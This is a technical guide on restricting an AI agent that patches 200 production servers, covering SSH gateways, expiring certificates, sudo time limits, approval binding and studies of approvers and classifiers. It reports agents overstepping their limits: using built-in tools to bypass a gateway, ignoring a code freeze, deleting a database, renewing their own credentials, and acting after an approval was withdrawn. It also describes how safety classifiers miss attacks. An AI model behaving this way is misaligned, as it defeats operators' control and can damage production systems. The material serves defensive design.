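Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent harnesses whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still enabled. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. In his main experiment, no attack succeeded against any of 15 models with the gateway in place, but that result covers only requests that go through it.

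The company should remove the maintenance agent's built-in tools, or run them in a virtual machine that has no network route to the servers. The servers should accept SSH connections only from the gateway and the emergency login. The agent must also have no access to the cloud provider's controls, which bypass SSH.

Microsoft says it found two such gaps in its own redesign and has closed both. In one, the agent could carry out a blocked action through another execution channel that skipped the checks. In the other, an outside server that supplied tools to the agent could expand what those tools did after Microsoft had approved them, and the protocol connecting the server to the agent had no way to detect the change. A company that reviews tools only at installation would miss the second gap.

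Handles and gateways also don't remove secrets from the output of a permitted command, such as a password that a failed installation script prints. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes sensitive text from tool output before the model reads it. Such a filter can only remove what it recognises, so it can easily miss a password made of ordinary words. The diagnosis session needs the filter much more than the patch interface does, because the session reads raw logs, while the interface largely avoids the problem by returning fixed fields.

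The gateway also brings its own risks. Google has long made its engineers send risky commands through gateways it calls safe proxies, and it lists their drawbacks. A proxy becomes unavailable if it or something it depends on fails, so Google runs several copies. Its access rules can contain mistakes, which Google tries to reduce with templates and safe defaults. The proxy also gives attackers a central target.

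Google limits the last risk by running each request with the caller's rights, so its proxy has few privileges of its own. But an attacker who controls an SSH gateway that holds the patchbot key can send requests to all 200 servers. The forced command, the signed plans and the rate limiter still apply, so they are worth keeping after the gateway is installed.

When the gateway is down, the agent has to wait, and engineers use break-glass access for anything urgent. Barrett and colleagues advise restricting that access to a small team, allowing the most sensitive kind only from particular physical locations, and testing it regularly. An engineer should patch the gateway during the day, as with the plan signer and the rate limiter.

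Google estimates that its wider project to end direct human access to production could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. The figure covers much more than the proxies and predates Google's use of agents in this role.

### Google's safeguards for its own agents

In *AI in SRE* (2026), Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google applies the same idea to agents. An agent called AI Operator investigates alerts and chooses a remedy, such as diverting traffic from a failing site. It can't carry out the remedy itself, so it selects a tool from an approved list and submits a request to Actus, a separate control system that turns the request into a concrete plan.

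Before executing the plan, Actus performs a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress. If the risk seems too high, it sends the request to a person. The tools behind Actus must also be unable to take down production on their own, whoever calls them.

Google's agents have identities separate from those of its engineers, receive access only on demand, and leave a record that nobody can alter. A set of controls called the "Red Button" lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or require all agents to get approval before acting.

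Google and Microsoft both enforce limits outside the model. Microsoft lets its agent write almost any command and contains the effects in a microVM, which suits investigations where nobody can list the necessary commands in advance. Google has its agent choose from known remedies. Patching is much closer to Google's case, and the patch interface's "plan" operation is already a counterpart to the dry run.

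Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents. They also report that other AI tools, which help engineers investigate, shortened the time to contain an incident by 10 per cent in one case and roughly 44 per cent in another. They don't say how many harmful actions Actus has blocked or let through.

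## Time limits on elevated access

The gateway now holds the patchbot key, but the key still works at noon on a Thursday, when no patching is scheduled. The agent could ignore an instruction to patch only during the Tuesday window, just as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. The company can enforce the window by granting access when it opens and revoking it when it closes.

With just-in-time access, a system grants elevated access for one task and withdraws it afterwards. Somebody files a change ticket that names the servers, the work and the hours. At the scheduled time, a program checks that the ticket is approved and the window is open, then issues the access. The patching job uses the access, the access expires, and a program records the outcome in the ticket.

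### Red Hat's design with Ansible and ServiceNow

Red Hat published a design of this kind in July 2026, with Ansible doing the work and ServiceNow holding the tickets. Each ticket lists the target servers, the start and end times, and the account that will do the patching. Once the ticket has approval, ServiceNow reads the two times from it. At the start time, it has Ansible run a job that adds a small file to the sudo settings of each target server. For an account named svc-patch, the file would contain this rule:

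```
svc-patch ALL=(ALL) NOPASSWD: ALL
```

At the end time, ServiceNow starts a second job that deletes the file. Another job can add the results to the ticket and close it.

The rule lets the account run anything as root, so the sample limits when the account has access but not what it can do. A company that patches through Ansible can't easily narrow the rule, because Ansible doesn't work with a list of permitted commands. Only root can add a file to the sudo settings, so the job that grants access needs root access too. Some standing access therefore remains, and the company has to protect the granting job as carefully as a root key.

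The sample job also has a dangerous default. If the ticket's target field is empty, the job grants access on every server in its inventory.

Access is removed only if the second job reaches the server. If web-014 is restarting or has lost its network connection at 04:00, the job fails there and the file stays. Red Hat tells readers to decide, before using the design in production, how to remove access after a failed job and what to do when work runs past the end time.

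The ticket needs protection too. Red Hat allows an automated process to file one, and approval can be a standing agreement for routine changes. An agent that files its own tickets, as Itential's does, might then open an access window for itself during working hours. The company with 200 servers checks every ticket against a maintenance calendar that the agent can't edit.

### Inside an SSH certificate

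An SSH certificate doesn't need a second job to end it, because it carries its own end time. It consists of a public key and a set of restrictions, signed by a certificate authority, a service whose own public key the servers trust. Damien Miller (2026), in *SSH Certificate Format*, a draft standard, sets out the fields. (He works on OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, and is not the Todd Miller who maintains sudo.)

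The company runs its certificate authority on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. At 02:29 on 8 December, just before the batch of 15, the gateway makes a new key pair and sends the public half to the authority with the ticket number. The authority checks the ticket and the calendar, then returns this certificate:

| Field | Value | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The gateway's new key | Checks that the caller holds the private half |
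| Serial number | 4107 | Refuses the certificate if this number is on its revocation list |
| Identifier | plan-2291-batch-2 | Writes it to the login log |
| Permitted names | patch-web-014 and 14 others | Looks for the name that it accepts |
| Valid after | 02:29 | Refuses earlier logins |
| Valid before | 02:59 | Refuses later logins |
| Source address | 192.0.2.20, the gateway | Refuses logins from anywhere else |
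| Forced command | /usr/local/sbin/patch-gate | Runs this program, whatever the caller requests |
| Extensions | None | Provides no terminal and no forwarding of other connections |

In the simplest case, the permitted name is an account, such as patchbot. But patchbot exists on all 200 servers, and a user certificate has no field for the server it is meant for. Miller leaves it to each server to decide what the names mean, so the company gives every server a name of its own. On web-014, this line replaces the permanent key in patchbot's key list:

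```
cert-authority,restrict,principals="patch-web-014",from="192.0.2.20",command="/usr/local/sbin/patch-gate" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... authority
```

The line repeats the address and the command in case the authority is compromised. Miller warns that an attacker who steals the authority's signing key, or tricks the authority into signing, can make certificates that every server trusting it will accept. If an administrator has set a server to trust the authority for all its accounts, a forged certificate might open the root account. Here the servers trust the authority only for patchbot, so a forger could run only the five patch operations, and only from the gateway's address. Miller also recommends keeping the signing key in a separate service or in special hardware, or offline when it isn't needed.

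In an SSH certificate, the source address and the forced command are critical options. A server must refuse a certificate if it doesn't recognise one of the critical options, whereas it ignores extensions it doesn't recognise. A server that doesn't support one of these restrictions should therefore lock the agent out rather than let it in without the restriction.

Most of the risk comes from certificate fields left blank by mistake. By default, a certificate has practically no time limit and is valid for all users, according to OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen*, the manual for the program that makes these certificates. OpenSSH's *Call for testing* for version 10.3 announced that an empty list of names would no longer match everything, because one mistake by an authority could create a very powerful certificate. The OpenSSH release notes explain that the old behaviour applied when a key list used the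 "principals" setting, as patchbot's does, so a certificate with no names would still work on any server with an older version. The company's authority should refuse to sign a certificate with a blank name, time, address or command.

A certificate is hard to revoke before it expires. Miller's draft defines no method for this, though it recommends that servers have some way to refuse individual certificates. OpenSSH can use a compact list of revoked serial numbers, but the company has to copy the list to every server, and each serial number defaults to zero unless somebody sets it. A 30-minute certificate may be about to expire by the time the list arrives. In an emergency, the stop switch at the gateway and the rate limiter is faster.

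### Sessions that outlast the certificate

The server checks the validity period at login. It doesn't close the connection when the period ends, so a session that starts at 02:58 can still be open at 03:30.

The same gap exists for other kinds of permission. In 2020, an administrator reported on a Fedora Project mailing list that a user's existing SSH session stayed active after he removed the user from the group allowed to log in to the server. He considered this a vulnerability. Many administrators would probably expect the removal to end the session.

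The OpenSSH timeouts that look relevant deal with inactivity or lost connections, so a busy agent would not trigger ChannelTimeout or UnusedConnectionTimeout. OpenBSD's *sshd_config* describes ChannelTimeout, which closes a session after a set period without traffic and is off by default. Programs started in the session may keep running, and the client can open another session over the same connection without logging in again. UnusedConnectionTimeout ends connections that have had no open sessions or other channels for some time, according to the OpenSSH notes quoted in *History log of /freebsd/crypto/openssh/regress/channel-timeout.sh*.

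Two other settings, ClientAliveInterval and ClientAliveCountMax, control how the server checks whether a client still responds. With an interval of 15 seconds and the default count of 3, the server drops an unresponsive client after about 45 seconds. ADMIN Magazine explains that a count of zero used to end inactive sessions as a side effect, and that a security guide for Red Hat's Linux recommended using it this way. In newer versions, a count of zero means the server never disconnects the client. Red Hat's *SSH server no longer terminate inactive sessions when setting ClientAliveCountMax=0* confirms that this method stopped working in version 8.6 of its Linux. A company that followed the old advice may wrongly believe that its inactive sessions still time out.

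Some gateways can close connections when a certificate expires. Teleport does this through a policy called disconnect_expired_cert, which is separate from its idle timeout. The company's own gateway opens a connection for one request, closes it after the reply, and closes any connection still open when the certificate expires. If an attacker on the gateway kept a connection open past expiry, the limits of the patch interface would still apply, and the rate limiter would issue no permits outside the window. A reboot during patching also closes any open connection.

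Since OpenSSH 10.1, ssh-agent, the client-side program that holds a user's SSH keys, deletes any certificate loaded into it about five minutes after the certificate expires. This doesn't affect open sessions.

### Sudo's start, end and timeout settings

Sudo can also restrict a rule to certain hours. The manual hosted by Arch Linux describes NOTBEFORE and NOTAFTER, which give the rule a start and an end. If the company's local time is one hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), this rule covers the window on 8 December:

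```
patchbot ALL=(root) NOTBEFORE=20261208010000Z NOTAFTER=20261208030000Z NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/patch-run
```

The Z at the end of each time means UTC. The rule stops working at 04:00 local time even if nobody deletes it, which would fix the main weakness in Red Hat's sample. If the second job couldn't reach web-014, the file would stay there but no longer grant any access.

The drawback of dated sudo rules is that something with root access has to install a new rule on 200 servers every week. Certificates avoid this because the servers' settings don't change from week to week. The company therefore uses certificates for the patch interface and leaves patchbot's sudo rule undated. Dated rules suit a company that already uses a method like Red Hat's.

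The third setting, TIMEOUT, limits how long a command can run before sudo terminates it. This may be useful for a report that sometimes hangs, but it is a bad idea for a package installer, which could stop with half its files replaced.

Sudo's password cache is easy to confuse with these limits. After an engineer enters her password, sudo doesn't ask for it again for a set period, which was five minutes by default when Napier wrote. He warned that an attacker who could run programs in her account could use sudo during that period without knowing the password. An agent working under an engineer's own account could do the same. The cache doesn't matter for patchbot because its sudo rule doesn't require a password.

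### Counting the server-hours

Server-hours can measure the effect of a time limit. One server-hour means a credential works on one server for one hour, so a credential that works on one server all week provides 168 server-hours of access.

| Credential | Calculation | Server-hours a week | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | 200 × 168 | 33,600 | 100% |
| One 2-hour certificate for all servers | 200 × 2 | 400 | 1.2% |
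| One 30-minute certificate for each batch | 200 × 0.5 | 100 | 0.3% |

The last figure doesn't depend on batch size, since each server belongs to exactly one batch. It holds only if every batch finishes on one certificate, so a delayed batch or a rollback increases it.

These figures are a fair guide to the risk from a thief who copies a credential and tries it later. They understate the time limit's benefit for old copies, because the gateway makes a new key for every batch and a key found in last month's backup will never work again. But the limit does little more than delay an intruder who stays on the gateway, since they can wait for Tuesday and use each new certificate as it arrives.

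A time limit does even less to stop an agent that goes wrong while working, because the certificate is still valid then. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and a 30-minute certificate lasts 200 times as long.

Server-hours also don't measure what a credential can do. Red Hat's sample rule, applied to all 200 servers for two hours, gives 400 server-hours of unrestricted root access. A permanent patchbot key gives 33,600 server-hours of access to five operations, three of which require a signed plan and a permit. If the company could have only one, it should choose the permanent key, because limits on what the agent can run matter more than limits on when it can run it. A company that starts with expiry dates because they are easier may achieve a good percentage while leaving its fleet poorly protected.

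Expiry also fails if the agent can renew its own access, as Microsoft's agent did after its GitHub credential ran out. At the company with 200 servers, the agent has no tool for requesting a certificate. The gateway requests one when the rate limiter releases a batch.

### Access that expires during an installation

The server checks a certificate only at login, so its expiry can interrupt a running installation only if other measures enforce it after login.

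Suppose a company uses Red Hat's method, and an Ansible job stops a database, updates it and restarts it. Ansible runs these as separate steps, each with its own use of sudo. If the second job deletes the sudo rule at 04:00, after the update but before the restart, the account no longer has the right to start the database, so it stays down. A gateway that closes sessions on expiry can cause similar trouble if the installer stops when its connection closes.

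The company avoids this because patch-run keeps going when its connection drops, as the stop switch requires. Once patch-run has its permit, it starts the installation as a background job on the server and saves the result locally. If the gateway misses the reply, it reads the new package versions later with a "status" request. The certificate therefore limits when somebody can start an installation, but an installation already under way can finish after the certificate expires.

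To prevent overruns, the rate limiter releases no new servers after a cut-off time. A server usually takes five minutes to install its updates and restart, but the company allows ten for a slow one and another ten for a rollback. The cut-off is therefore 03:40, 20 minutes before the 04:00 limit.

On a normal night, the cut-off makes no difference. The last batch of 120 servers is patched in groups of 20, one every five minutes from 03:15, so the final group starts at 03:40. If the earlier batches run ten minutes late, the last batch starts at 03:25 and only four of its six groups start before the cut-off. The other 40 servers wait until next week, but no server is left half-updated.

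Red Hat asks whether an overrunning job should stop, continue or trigger an exception process. The right choice depends on how far each server has got. Servers that haven't started should wait, and those in the middle of an installation should finish. If an installation is still running at 04:00, an engineer should look at it, because a hung installer may need manual intervention.

A certificate can also expire while its server is still installing an update that needs a reboot to take effect. The gateway can request another certificate for that server if enough of the window remains. Otherwise the server goes on a list for the morning, so that nobody counts it as patched.

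### Clocks and time zones

Every time limit depends on a clock, and a server's clock may be wrong. If web-014 runs five minutes slow, the certificate that starts at 02:29 won't work there until 02:34. If it runs 40 minutes slow, it will accept the certificate until 03:39, long after the batch has ended. A server that runs 40 minutes fast will treat the certificate as expired before the batch begins.

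The company starts each certificate a minute early to allow for small differences between clocks. To catch larger differences, the monitoring system compares all 200 clocks at 01:45, and the rate limiter leaves out any server whose clock is more than 30 seconds off. An engineer should then correct that clock, because issuing longer certificates instead would hide the fault and weaken the time limit on the other servers.

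Time zones cause bigger errors. The program *ssh-keygen* reads a certificate's start and end times in the computer's own time zone unless they end in Z, which means UTC (Ylonen, 2023). If somebody at a company one hour ahead of UTC adds a Z to 02:00 and 04:00 without converting them, the certificate works from 03:00 to 05:00 local time. The agent loses the first hour of its window and keeps its access for an hour after engineers think it has ended.

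With certificates, a time zone mistake can happen only at the certificate authority, because the finished certificate stores each time as a number of seconds that refers to the same moment on every server. Sudo rules are riskier because each server interprets a time without a Z in its own time zone. In December, the same rule would take effect seven hours earlier on a server set to Singapore time than on one set to German time.

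Night windows also fall in the hours when many countries change their clocks. In Germany, a Sunday window from 02:00 to 04:00 lasts one hour on the last Sunday in March and three hours on the last Sunday in October. The company's Tuesday window avoids both dates, but a schedule fixed in UTC would still be an hour off all summer. The calendar should store the local time and the time zone name, and the authority should calculate the UTC times for each window.

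### When the certificate authority is down

If the certificate authority fails at 02:00, the gateway gets no certificate and nothing gets patched. The same happens if the authority can't reach the ticket system, because it must not sign a certificate for a request it can't check. Red Hat likewise recommends failing safely when the system can't validate a change. This delays routine updates by a week.

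The company can make such a failure less likely by having the authority copy approved tickets at 18:00 and work from the copy. The ticket system then needn't be available at night, and the agent doesn't need standing access. But an engineer who cancels a change at 23:00 must also notify the authority.

The gateway can also collect all four certificates at 01:50, each with its own start time. If the certificate authority then fails at 02:40, later batches can still run, and the rate limiter can still hold them back if the canary group fails. But anyone who copies the gateway's files at 01:55 gets the certificates for the whole night, and the fixed times don't adjust when a batch runs late. If the authority is reliable, requesting each certificate as needed is better.

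A second authority would help too, though it gives the company another signing key to protect. The nightly patching run should exclude both the authority and the gateway.

Teleport's *Configuring Break-Glass SSH Access for Disaster Recovery* describes a program that keeps issuing emergency certificates for engineers, so that a valid one exists when the normal service fails. Teleport warns that anyone who can read these certificates can log in to every server set up to accept them, without session recording or audit logging. Because the program keeps renewing them, the certificates amount to standing access, and the company using them has to store them where neither the agent nor the gateway can read them.

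## Approval of each action

Even with a valid certificate and only five permitted operations, the agent can install a genuine update that brings down the live billing system. Approval requires somebody other than the agent to judge each change before it happens. Its value depends mainly on what the approver sees and how many other requests she has already answered that night.

### What the approver needs to see

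Most approval prompts in today's agents show a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found that such prompts give the approver the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. Some of those users had let the agent do everything without asking, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Others had approved a command when they couldn't tell what it would do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

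Even an expert can't always predict a command's effects from its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command for rebuilding a program. It deletes only leftover build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because their build instructions differ. Patching has the same problem, since "install the updates" reads the same on every server but the packages' scripts determine what happens.

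Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated container. It records which files changed and which network connections the command attempted, then sends a short report to an approver, which was another model in their tests. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without any approval, 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Caper, 7.8 per cent did, and Caper blocked 1.0 per cent of the harmless twins. When the same approver decided without Caper's report, 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins. It had no way to tell the two versions apart, so it was mostly blocking on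 suspicion. None of the tests included a tool that is harmless during a trial and does its damage later.

The company with 200 servers can apply this idea by installing the updates on network-isolated copies of a few servers and recording the changes. Such a trial would probably have missed Datadog's network fault.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent includes an example of a fuller prompt. At 3:47 AM, an alert reports high memory use on a production application. The agent proposes a restart and lists its evidence: memory has climbed since 01:30, there have been no recent deployments, and a restart fixed a similar incident in January. Approve and Deny buttons appear below. The approver can see the operation, the target and the evidence, which is far better than a bare command. But the prompt doesn't include what to do if the restart fails or how long the proposal remains valid.

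The company's own approval form, for the window on 8 December, looks like this:

```
PLAN 2291                    fingerprint 7c1e a94f 03d8 ...
Check first  billing-test: 3,140 connections from live billing today
             db-031: update converts the database format
Operation    install 14 updates (list attached), remove none
             reboot 163 servers, restart services on 36
Targets      199 servers (list attached); db-007 deferred
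Evidence     trial on 6 copies: 6 installed, 6 healthy after reboot
Way back     previous packages kept; for db-031, restore from backup
Valid        8 December 2026, 02:00-04:00, once for each server
```

The agent requests a draft plan from each server on Monday at 15:30, during a planning slot when the rate limiter issues no permits. An engineer reads the form at 16:30. She probably wouldn't notice "billing-test" in a list of 199 names, so the form lists unusual servers first. She sees from the connection count that the server is in live use despite its name, and she removes it from the plan. The plan signer then issues a new form for the remaining 198.

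*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so the approval prompt includes a line on this. For db-031, the line shows the approver that rollback won't work, which is a good reason to check that last night's backup exists.

The approval form takes its contents from the servers, the monitoring system and the trial. The agent writes none of it, because an agent can argue persuasively that a dangerous command is safe, and an engineer can believe it. Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its automatic approver for a similar reason.

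### Binding the approval to the plan

The engineer approves the plan at 16:30 on Monday, and the agent uses her approval more than nine hours later. In the meantime someone might change the plan or a server, or she might change her mind.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each describes a flaw, since fixed, that let an agent do something its approval did not cover. In 12 of them, nothing changed after the approval, but the product ran more than the approval had named, such as arguments that the prompt hadn't displayed. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the product ran the new version under the old approval. The collection shows that such flaws occur in widely used products but can't show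 how common they are.

When an agent works in a browser, a web page can change an action after the user approves it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a page that shows a harmless payee while the user reads the prompt, then swaps in another after the user clicks. The proposed defence records the payee and amount at approval, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and aborts if they differ.

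For patching, the fingerprint on the form is a hash of the entire plan, including every package version and every server. The engineer approves the plan by signing that hash, and the plan signer signs only a plan with the same hash. If somebody later changes one version number, the hash no longer matches and patch-run rejects the plan.

The fingerprint does not protect against changes outside the plan. Santos-Grueiro therefore sets out five conditions that a system should check at the moment of the change itself:

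| Condition | What must hold when web-014 installs plan 2291 |
|---|---|
| Grant | The engineer has not withdrawn her approval |
| Premise | web-014 still has the package versions on which the plan was based |
| Dependency | The canary group has passed its checks |
| Binding | The request names the approved plan, server and operation |
| Eligibility | Nobody has used the stop switch or replaced the plan |

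A single approval has to meet all five conditions. Suppose plan 2291 has been approved, but an engineer installs a newer library on web-014 on Monday evening, which makes the plan out of date for that server. A colleague approves plan 2292, which matches the new version, but withdraws that approval an hour later after reading about a bug. The approval for plan 2291 is still in force. A program that checks separately for a valid approval and a plan that matches the server could find both and install an update that nobody currently approves.

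The correct rule requires a single approval *J* that satisfies every condition *c* (∃*J* ∀*c*). The careless program checks only that each condition is satisfied by some approval (∀*c* ∃*J*), so different approvals may satisfy different conditions. Santos-Grueiro proved in the proof checker Lean that the correct rule excludes such mixtures, provided the services that attest to each condition are honest.

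Agents can't be relied on to notice a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only if its approval and the facts behind it still held, then altered either the approval or the facts partway through the task. When the models weren't told of the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In some runs the agent had no way to find out, but in others it could have checked with a tool it already had. When the models were explicitly told, the count fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

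Agent software often doesn't reread an approval before running the approved action. Santos-Grueiro found this in LangChain and OpenHands, two frameworks for building agents. A company that builds its patching agent on one of them has to add the check itself.

At the company with 200 servers, the rate limiter rereads the approval before it issues each permit. A permit works once and expires after a minute. If the engineer withdraws her approval at 02:50, no server can start an installation after 02:51. This check should add negligible delay, since a comparable one took less than a millisecond on average in Santos-Grueiro's tests.

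### A second person's approval

Multi-party authorization requires one authorised person to approve another's request. Google applies it through one of its safe proxies, the Tool Proxy. When an engineer asks to stop a production job, the proxy checks that she belongs to the permitted group. If a member of a second, named group then approves the request, the proxy runs the command and returns the output to her.

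Not every command needs approval. Google, for example, lets engineers list resource use without it but requires it for deleting data or shutting down a service. Even emergency SSH access needs a second person. The one exception is when Google has locked itself out, and the keys for that are stored offline in tamper-resistant hardware.

Barrett and colleagues explain that a second person who must approve an action can catch mistakes, and that an attacker then has to compromise or deceive two people instead of one. They prefer approving small operations to approving broad access, because the approver knows much better what she is permitting. An engineer who approves "apply 2291" has a complete list of the changes, but one who approves a root login for the agent has very little idea what it will do.

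They also warn about social pressure. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at her desk. They advise against building such a system until it is clear that people can say no, and recommend having somebody else audit a share of the approvals. An agent has no seniority, but if an engineer refuses its request at 02:40, someone will still ask about the unfinished work in the morning.

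Google found that if everyone uses the same kind of workstation, an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into the approver's too. For its riskiest operations, Google therefore also asks the requester to confirm on a phone with stricter security. The company should have its engineers approve plans on a device the agent can't access. If an engineer approves a plan in the terminal where the agent runs commands, the agent may be able to approve its own plan.

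Smaller organisations can get a version of this from Square's *sudo_pair*, a free plugin for sudo. When an engineer asks to run a command as root, sudo waits until a colleague approves it. According to the Sudo project, the colleague sees the command's output on her own screen and can end the session. She must also be allowed to become root herself. Square blocks input piped in from another program because the colleague couldn't see it.

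The plugin has gaps that matter more for an agent than for a person. Root is always exempt, so an agent that logs in as root needs no approval. An administrator can also exempt whole groups, such as the staff on call. A separate script checks that the requester and approver are different people because, according to a comment in the code of Docs.rs' *sudo_pair 1.0.0*, the operating system identifies the connecting user to the plugin only as root. An agent that controls two accounts with sudo rights could use one to approve requests from the other.

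Nobody could watch 200 root sessions in one night, so the plugin suits emergency ("break-glass") access much better than routine patching. The bank Monzo (2023) similarly separates planned changes from urgent ones. Its planned infrastructure changes go through code review. For urgent changes that no automated process covers, it wanted pairs of engineers to raise their rights together for a limited time. Working in pairs requires two people on call, which is a drawback for a small company.

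### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

All of this assumes that the approver reads what she approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published test of that assumption with coding agents. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate model that judges each proposed command) replaces the user's approval, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier did better than people.

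Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier caught 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

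| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers caught only 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a person is less useful as a second check than the separate rates would suggest.

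Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and published the results to justify making that product the default. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and faced no consequences for clicking Approve. An administrator who will have to repair the damage has much more reason to read each prompt. Anthropic also chose the commands, and doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. We can therefore infer little about a careful engineer from the exact figure of 13.6 per cent. The decline over a session is more worrying, because routine prompts are just as repetitive in real work.

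People can do considerably better in other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven that went beyond the task. They probably stayed alert because the prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third of them called for a refusal, whereas nearly every prompt in a real patching run is harmless.

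Yan also let one group set standing rules in advance to always allow, always ask about, or never allow an action. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until someone reads the prompt, and when prompted, the group approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. It blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on each action individually.

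In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of prompts for single commands but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones, but it does suggest that they read plans and think about them.

### What the classifier misses

The company might let a classifier approve all of the agent's overnight commands if it catches 89 per cent of dangerous ones at any hour, but other tests give less encouraging results.

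In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier missed about nine of 52 real cases (17 per cent) in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but accepted a loose request as consent. A user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting a project's shared history. Similarly, a classifier might treat "get everything patched tonight" as permission to delete old backups to free up space.

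Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this weakness on operations work. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks such as restarting services, cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The products' automatic checkers approved 54 to 93 per cent of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. Claude Code's checker approved the smallest share, 13 of 24, but it also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions.

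Most of these misses resulted from missing information. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that only one person's files were up for deletion. When Yang and colleagues added the permitted scope to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again, misses fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the scope stated. A precise plan therefore seems to help even before anyone checks it.

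These results are consistent with Anthropic's experiment, which showed its testers and classifier commands that were clearly dangerous. Most of the actions in Yang and colleagues' study were instead ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, which is the greater risk in patching. A classifier can't distinguish rebooting "billing-test" from rebooting any other server, and Anthropic's classifier can't take a failed health check into account because it doesn't read the output of commands.

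False alarms could also end a night run early. With no user present, Claude Code's auto mode ends the process after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 1,200 commands would bring about five false blocks, and the run could still finish. At the 37 per cent that Yang and colleagues measured, the run would reach 20 blocks after about 54 changes.

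Auto mode did little to stop hidden effects in Wu and colleagues' tests, where 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. They used a small OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't show how well Anthropic's own model would do. But any classifier that reads only the conversation and the command would have trouble detecting harmful effects hidden inside a tool.

Anthropic has also commissioned adversarial tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, planted synthetic attacks in recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without the classifier, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so most of the protection comes from the models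 themselves.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Patching 200 production servers as root surely qualifies.

### From 1,200 prompts to one plan

Suppose the agent needs six commands for each server: refresh the package list, list the updates, install them, restart a service, reboot, and check the server's health. For 200 servers, that makes 1,200 commands. An engineer who approves each one during the two-hour window has six seconds per prompt and no time for anything else. She reaches her fiftieth prompt after five minutes. By their fiftieth prompt, the figure for Anthropic's testers had fallen to about 5 per cent.

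Three of the six commands change something important, so she would still get 600 prompts, one every 12 seconds, if the agent asked only about those. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and compares two imagined reviewers. One gets five requests and reads them all, while the other has approved 300 harmless ones by the time a malicious one arrives.

The company requires far fewer decisions than it would if every action needed approval. An engineer approves the plan on Monday, and a person or a program decides whether to continue after the canary group is patched. Otherwise, only exceptions need a decision. If 2 per cent of the 200 servers run into trouble, there are four exceptions and six decisions in all, each with its own form.

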